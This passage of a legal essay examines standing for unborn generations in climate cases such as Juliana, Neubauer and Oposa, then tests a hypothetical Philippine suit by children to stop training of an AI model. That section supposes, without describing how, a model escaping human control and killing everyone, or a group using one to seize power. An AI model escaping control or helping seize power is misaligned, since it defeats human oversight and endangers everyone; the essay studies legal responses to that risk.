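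The living plaintiffs then lost on standing too. In 2020 the federal appeals court threw the case out and told them to take the issue to the political branches, as ABA Journal's *Climate change case that 'ignited a movement' ends with Supreme Court's cert denial* reports. Aiken let the plaintiffs try again after a newer Supreme Court decision, but the appeals court held that the decision did not help them, according to University College Cork's *Juliana v US*, and ordered her to dismiss the case. The US Supreme Court refused to hear it on 24 March 2025. The Justice Department (2025) complained that the suit had tied up the government "for nearly a decade". Better arguments about the unborn would not have saved the case, because it failed on redressability, meaning that the courts doubted their power to order a remedy for anyone.

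### The future freedom of the living

German complainants did better by not claiming rights on behalf of the unborn. The *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) of the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, is usually called *Neubauer* after one of the complainants. It concerned a law that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 but did not properly regulate emissions after that. The court stated that unborn people and future generations "do not yet carry any fundamental rights in the present", but noted that the complainants were relying on their own rights.

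The German court reasoned from a carbon budget. Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere more or less permanently, any limit on warming leaves a fixed amount that people can still emit. Article 20a of the German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and therefore to reach climate neutrality eventually. The more Germans emitted before 2030, the faster they would have to stop afterwards, and since nearly everything people do causes emissions, a sudden stop would restrict nearly every freedom. Many of the complainants would still be alive when that happened. The law had therefore already begun to determine their future freedom, and it would be too late to complain once the restrictions arrived.

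They won on that ground. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to regulate the targets from 2031 onwards. Practically everyone in Germany was in the same position, but a complainant there does not have to be worse affected than other people. Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the argument, since German restrictions would never apply to them. The court also found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health from climate change. Gallarati remarks that the court paradoxically protected a "right to pollute".

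Some writers nevertheless cite *Neubauer* as a victory for the unborn. Hartwig (2024) describes it as a verdict "defending the rights of future generations", which is hard to reconcile with what the court wrote.

Gallarati recommends the German approach because living plaintiffs can speak for themselves, but he recognises that it seems to reach only one lifetime ahead. He answers that older people must not leave the young so much to do for *their* successors that it unfairly restricts the freedom of the young, who owe the same to the next generation, and so on. But the young lose freedom only if they have a duty to their successors and can do something burdensome to fulfil it. If nobody can dig up the buried waste that will leak in two hundred years, the living lose no freedom over it, so none of them could bring a *Neubauer* claim.

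The same dependence exists in *Neubauer*. If the German state were free to let the climate warm, nobody would face harsh restrictions after 2030. The complainants' freedom was at risk because the constitution would one day require those restrictions, partly to protect people who have no rights yet.

### Duties that the state owes to nobody in particular

German lawyers call a duty of this kind objective. Pinto e Netto explains it using the legal philosopher Robert Alexy's account, in which an individual right connects a holder, someone who owes the holder something, and the thing owed. An objective duty binds the state, but no one holds a corresponding right, so neither the non-existence objection nor the non-identity problem applies. The state can have a duty now to leave the country habitable in 2200, whoever is living there.

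Such a duty is difficult to enforce in court. In *Neubauer* the judges held that Article 20a binds the legislature and that courts can apply it, but that nobody can file a constitutional complaint based on it alone. They noted that it stands outside the section on fundamental rights and that the legislature had decided in 1994 against adding an individual right to environmental protection. In *Oposa*, Davide had let children enforce a similar provision that was also outside the Bill of Rights. The German court turned away two environmental associations that appeared as "advocates of nature", though it admitted that the environmental mandate would obviously have more effect if individuals could enforce it. The court could consider Article 20a only because living complainants had challenged restrictions on their own freedom. A law that restricts freedom must comply with the whole constitution,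 so the court checked the emission targets against Article 20a and found no breach.

A legislature or a court can adopt a standing rule that lets citizens sue without showing that unborn people hold rights, as the Philippine Supreme Court did with the citizen suit in 2010. Under such a rule, if a statute forbade burying waste, a citizen could sue to enforce it.

Objective duties have a political drawback, which the German jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde described in 1990. If judges enforce broad principles across the whole legal order, power moves from parliament to the constitutional court. Feliciano feared much the same in *Oposa*. But giving rights to future people would not avoid this problem, because judges would still have to decide how much forest or carbon those people are entitled to.

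### Whether to recognise such rights anyway

The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations (2023), drafted by experts and not binding on any state, take the opposite view from the German court. They treat generations that do not yet exist as holders of human rights and tell states to restrict activities that undermine those rights, such as the unsustainable use of natural resources. They also rule out any right to be born and any obligation to give birth, a position close to Feinberg's. One argument for recognizing future generations' rights is that human rights treaties protect everyone and set no time limit, so excluding later people discriminates against them by date of birth.

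Pinto e Netto answers that legislators write constitutional rights to last, so that people acquire them when they come into existence. This refutes the argument from the treaties' wording. It is less reassuring about people who will acquire their rights after the forest is gone, and to protect them she has to rely on the objective duty.

Other supporters cite court rulings. In *Beyond Oposa*, J. Quising presents *Oposa* as one of the rulings that recognised fairness between generations and gave standing to the unborn, and argues that courts are strengthening that principle as customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that courts have increasingly read the rights of future generations into constitutions, at least since *Oposa*. Pinto e Netto thinks that this literature blurs the distinctions between permission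 to sue, duties of the state and rights of the unborn. A good example she gives is *Urgenda*, the 2019 case in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions. The passage she quotes from the judgment is about dangers to "the current generation", although scholars have cited the case as protecting the rights of future generations.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences states face for harming the climate, including consequences for people of "present and future generations". In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the court treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing obligations, but it gave the unborn no right to sue. Advisory opinions are not binding, and only states can bring disputes before the court.

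Pinto e Netto also argues on practical grounds that if everyone who will ever live held rights today, almost any law would endanger somebody's rights, and judges could not weigh claims without knowing who held them or what they contained. This is persuasive against giving future people a full set of rights, including political and social ones, as she reads the Maastricht Principles to do. It is much less persuasive against a short list, such as rights to clean air and fertile soil. She adds that these rights would not change the economic system behind climate change, but the same is true of most legal rights.

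She is more convincing when she says that talk of the unborn can make a present danger look distant. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled on a climate case brought by Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. By her account, the court relied on equality and on the state's duties to vulnerable people living there now, and declined to treat future generations as separate right-holders. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors reply that the rights of the unborn are a "powerful device" for getting urgent action when governments fail to act. That may be true, but the plaintiffs in Manila, Bogotá and The Hague could all point to living people in danger, so none of these courts had to rule on a harm that would affect only people not yet born.

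## What longtermist legal scholars take from the case, and whether it fits AI risk

Legal longtermism, the view that law and legal institutions ought to protect the far future, is mainly concerned with harm to people not yet born. It grew out of philosophical longtermism, whose supporters argue that the long-run future matters enormously because so many people may live in it. They worry less about forests than about events that could end human history or permanently ruin it, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can control. Legal longtermists have so far used *Oposa* more as an example than as a foundation for their arguments, though it looks like an obvious precedent.

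### The Legal Priorities Project

Researchers at Harvard University started the Legal Priorities Project, now called the Institute for Law & AI, in late 2019 and introduced it publicly in 2020. The project aimed to create a research field in which legal scholars would first work out which problems to tackle and then do the legal work on them. The governance of advanced AI came first on its list. Its 2021 agenda, *Legal Priorities Research*, by Winter, Schuett and colleagues, added synthetic biology and the design of institutions.

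Litigation was a small part of the Legal Priorities Project's work. In its review of 2022, the project listed an internal report on long-term impact litigation among about two dozen papers, blog posts and other projects, and announced that it would concentrate more on AI. It also did research connected with the Maastricht Principles, which were then in draft. It believed that states already had duties to reduce existential risks, including the risk from "unaligned artificial intelligence", and welcomed the principles because they would bring those duties together.

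*Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), a chapter by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter of the Project, lists *Oposa* in its references with *Neubauer*, *Urgenda*, *Juliana* and *Rabab Ali*, but dates the decision a month too early. The chapter is an opinion survey of 2,938 laypeople in ten countries, not including the Philippines.

Two reviewers of an earlier survey by Martínez and Winter contradict each other about the case. A review republished by the Environmental Law Institute lists *Oposa*, which it misdates to 1994, among a handful of cases in which courts granted standing to future generations. Riley Harris, summarising the same survey, writes that future generations "have never been allowed to sue" and that no country explicitly allows it. Harris is more accurate about the decision, since Davide gave standing to living children and let them speak for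 the unborn. But the 2010 Philippine rules do explicitly let a citizen sue on behalf of "generations yet unborn".

### What legal academics think

For that earlier survey, Martínez and Winter asked 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking and common-law world whether existing doctrine offered a reasonable legal basis for giving various groups standing. In a companion study, *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they asked 1,061 American adults which groups *should* be able to sue, at least sometimes.

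| Group | Legal academics who saw a reasonable legal basis for standing | US adults who thought the group should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|
| People in the jurisdiction | 99% | 90.6% |
| People outside it | 90% | 71.3% |
| The environment | 74% | 60.5% |
| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% | 43.8% |
| Non-human animals | 59% | 47.7% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% | 41.4% |

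The academics' figures are striking, but Martínez and Winter counted respondents who only leaned towards yes along with those who accepted the proposition. A lawyer can also see a reasonable legal basis for a claim and still expect it to lose, as *Juliana* did. According to Harris, four fifths of the respondents were at least somewhat liberal, and few came from Asia (9.3 per cent) or Africa (5.2 per cent). An American judge also has to apply the *Lujan* test, however many professors would prefer a different one.

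The American adults wanted much more legal protection for people living over a century from now. They rated the present level at 25 out of 100 and the right level at 63. Yet only 41 per cent would let those people sue, while 67 per cent would let corporations sue, even though they wanted to protect corporations least of all the groups. Evidently people can want the law to protect a group without wanting that group to be able to sue. Respondents in the ten-country survey were more favourable to standing for future people.

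In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Martínez and Winter conclude from the first two surveys that legal longtermism is "a democratic mandate". That conclusion is too strong, because respondents could give every group a high score without trading one group's protection against another's. The later survey partly answers this objection, since its respondents put future people ahead of present ones in some lawmaking scenarios.

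The academics also judged whether the law offers predictable, feasible ways to influence the future a century or more from now. About 75 per cent thought it does in general. Among the seven specific topics, agreement was highest for climate change, at 84 per cent, and lowest for AI, at 56 per cent. Nuclear war was at 66 per cent and synthetic biology at 65 per cent. The researchers first published these answers in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so they are poor evidence of what academics think about AI law now.

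The answers about the next thousand years are not quite consistent. Only 41 per cent thought the law could predictably influence a future that distant, but 55 per cent thought environmental law, which is part of the law, could. Harris suggests that experts underestimate the law when asked about it in the abstract. That may be right, but it is equally possible that they had never thought about the year 3000 and were guessing.

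### Constitutions that mention future generations

In *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, another paper from the Project, Araujo and Koessler (2021) found that 81 of 196 constitutions (41 per cent) mention future generations. They report in a 2022 Verfassungsblog summary of the same title that older references were mostly ceremonial phrases in preambles, while those written since 1990 more often concern the environment and impose duties on the state. A few constitutions refer explicitly to rights of future generations, but Araujo and Koessler found no case in which anyone had enforced such a right.

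Mentioning future generations in a constitution does not give anybody standing or specify what the state must do. Article 20a of Germany's constitution refers to future generations, but the constitutional court held that they do not yet have fundamental rights. Under Article 112 of Norway's constitution, the right to a healthy environment must be safeguarded for future generations as well. The Norwegian Supreme Court accepted that the article has legal content but set a "very high" threshold for enforcing it.

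A constitution does not have to mention future generations for a court to let people sue on their behalf. The Philippine provision on a balanced ecology does not refer to them, and the preamble speaks only of "our posterity", so Justice Davide had to take the reference to future generations from an administrative code.

### A petition to stop an AI model

In a hypothetical case, a company in Manila is about to train an AI model. A group of children, joined by their parents, sue in Makati on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn, citing *Oposa*. They ask the court to stop the training because they allege that the model could escape human control and kill most or all people on Earth.

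Petitioners suing over AI risk would first need a right to invoke. The right to a balanced and healthful ecology is an odd fit, because an AI could kill every Filipino without harming the forests. The citizen suit would not help much, as it covers only environmental laws. Comer (2025), in *Is There a Right to Protection Against Environmental Existential Threats?*, writes that protection from existential threats is not yet widely recognised as a human right, even when the threat is environmental. The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* would extend human rights to everyone who will ever live, but they bind no state.

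Children suing over AI risk could make a stronger argument from Justice Davide's remark that the right to a sound environment concerns "self-preservation and self-perpetuation" and need not be written in the Constitution. If that right applies to logging, it applies even more clearly to extinction. But Justice Feliciano's objection that the right is too vague would also be stronger, because a right to self-preservation would cover AI, vaccines, nuclear power and the army.

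The children would also have trouble showing that the defendant had neglected a duty. Under the Philippine constitution, the state owns the forests, so Factoran was handing out public property, and his department's founding order required him to conserve it. The AI company, by contrast, would own the model and train it on chips it owns or rents. Unless Congress had ordered some agency to prevent dangerous training, the children could not name an official who was neglecting a duty. They would then have no cause of action, and the case could fail for that reason alone.

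An AI case would also involve no licence to cancel. Davide could reject the objection about contracts because a timber licence is a privilege that the state may withdraw. A company that needs no permit to train a model has no such privilege, so an order to stop would restrict its ordinary freedom to do business. Congress could impose that restriction under the police power, but a court that did so without a statute would be making policy itself. In 1990, Factoran's lawyers wrongly accused the children of wanting the court to do that.

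A licensing law would change this more than any theory about the unborn. Some 2026 proposals would let governments block risky training. If an agency had that power and approved the model, the children could challenge the approval as a grave abuse of discretion, much as the petitioners in *Oposa* challenged the logging licences. If the agency failed to act, they would have a harder time, as the petitioners in *Segovia* did, because a court cannot tell officials how to use their discretion.

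The evidence would be the hardest part. The *Oposa* plaintiffs' figures for the remaining forest and the yearly loss may have been wrong, but a surveyor could check them, and a judge could stop the logging halfway and save the rest. Experts disagree widely about how likely a new model is to cause harm, and there may be no halfway point at which a court could step in. The children might survive a motion to dismiss, but they would then have to prove their claims at trial, which the plaintiffs in *Oposa* never had to do.

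Philippine law makes some allowance for uncertainty. The 2010 Rules require judges to apply the precautionary principle when science has not fully established the link between an activity and its effect on the environment. In December 2015 the Supreme Court relied on that principle to prohibit field trials of a genetically modified aubergine that Greenpeace and others had challenged. That case is a closer precedent for AI than *Oposa* because it concerned a new technology whose dangers were disputed and an agency that had permitted tests of it.

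The aubergine case also shows that a lawsuit can take too long to matter. In July 2016 the court reversed itself and dismissed the case as moot, since the trials had finished and the permits had expired. In *Oposa*, more than three years passed between the demand letter and the ruling that the case could begin. A company can train an AI model in months, so unless the children obtained an emergency order, they would probably be arguing about a model that already existed.

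A suit over AI risk would be easier in one respect, because the children would have to sue only one company. Oposa avoided suing 92 logging companies and their law firms, and he eventually lost the case because of this.

### If nobody is left to represent

Suppose the children are right and the model would kill everyone. If they lose the case, the later generations they represent will never exist. If they win, those generations will exist and the model will not have harmed them. Either way, no one in those generations is ever injured by the model. This differs from the non-identity problem, in which future people exist and live with the damage.

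A claim on behalf of the unborn is weakest when the threat is extinction, which is one of the things legal longtermists care about most. Even Feinberg, who defended the rights of later generations, did not extend them to people who never come into existence.

The children would do better to rely on their own duty to the next generation. Davide's word "self-perpetuation" suggests that each generation ought to have a successor. A duty to keep the country going could be the kind of objective duty Pinto e Netto recommends. The court would still have to decide whether the children could enforce it.

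Future people are easier to represent in court when a catastrophe would leave survivors. If a small group used the model to seize power and the group's successors ruled for two hundred years, later Filipinos would exist and have many grounds for complaint.

### How small a risk is enough

If the danger is near, child plaintiffs have little need to sue on behalf of unborn generations, because they can plead the risk to their own lives. Oposa made a similar argument when, according to the Allard School of Law, he told the court that his three-year-old son would no longer see the forests by the age of ten.

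American courts have had to decide how small such a risk can be and still support standing. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The federal appeals court in Washington at first denied standing because it considered the risk trivial, but then reversed itself and accepted a lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would get cancer because of the rule. The group then lost on the merits.

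The case looks promising for the children because many AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe far above 1 in 200,000. But skin cancer strikes people separately, so in a large enough group somebody will almost certainly fall ill. Human extinction would kill everyone in the group together. If AI had a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing it, the chance that it harmed at least one member would also be 1 in 200,000, however large the group.

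Later rulings have also made the case less useful. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), the same appeals court required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a group does not have standing just because some of its many members will probably be affected. The children would also have to show that a court order could reduce the danger, a requirement that the *Juliana* plaintiffs failed to meet. If a competitor abroad were about to train a similar model, stopping the company in Manila might achieve very little.

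### Representing posterity outside the courts

Economists who advise regulators treat small risks differently. A 1 in 200,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 40,000 deaths on average, and an official doing a cost-benefit analysis can count those deaths without a plaintiff. In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project held a writing competition on how to include catastrophic risks in cost-benefit analysis. *Catastrophic Risk Review*, by the American law professor Michael Livermore, was one of two papers that won second prize.

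The problem with cost-benefit analysis is discounting, which gives effects less weight the later they occur. At 3 per cent a year, one of the standard rates in the US government's 2003 guidance, a death two hundred years from now counts for about 1/370 of a death today. Harris notes that most philosophers find this unjustified. Discounting matters less for a catastrophe that might happen in the next decade, because the deaths of people now alive would still count heavily at any normal rate. A bigger limitation for AI is that officials do these calculations when they regulate, so the calculations don't cover a company's decision to train a model.

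Other longtermists would rather change who makes the decisions. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the case for longtermism is stronger for institutions than for individuals. Tyler John and William MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose assessments of how new laws would affect posterity, assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to deliberate about the future, and a legislative chamber for future generations. A chamber could openly weigh the logger's daughter's school against the forest, which a judge cannot easily do, but its members would still have to guess what later people will want.

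Several countries have taken the more modest step of creating a commissioner or ombudsman for future generations. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, found that most of these bodies have no binding authority and rely on advocacy, reports and bringing people together. Few countries have such a body at all. *Litigating for the future*, a University of Eastern Finland study of eighty climate lawsuits, says this helps explain why people who want to represent future generations turn to the courts.

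Hungary's ombudsman can investigate complaints and also start or join lawsuits. An official like that would answer part of Leonen's objection to self-appointed representatives, because a parliament would have chosen the person who speaks for the unborn. But a parliament can also reduce that protection, as when Hungary replaced its separate commissioner for future generations with a weaker office.
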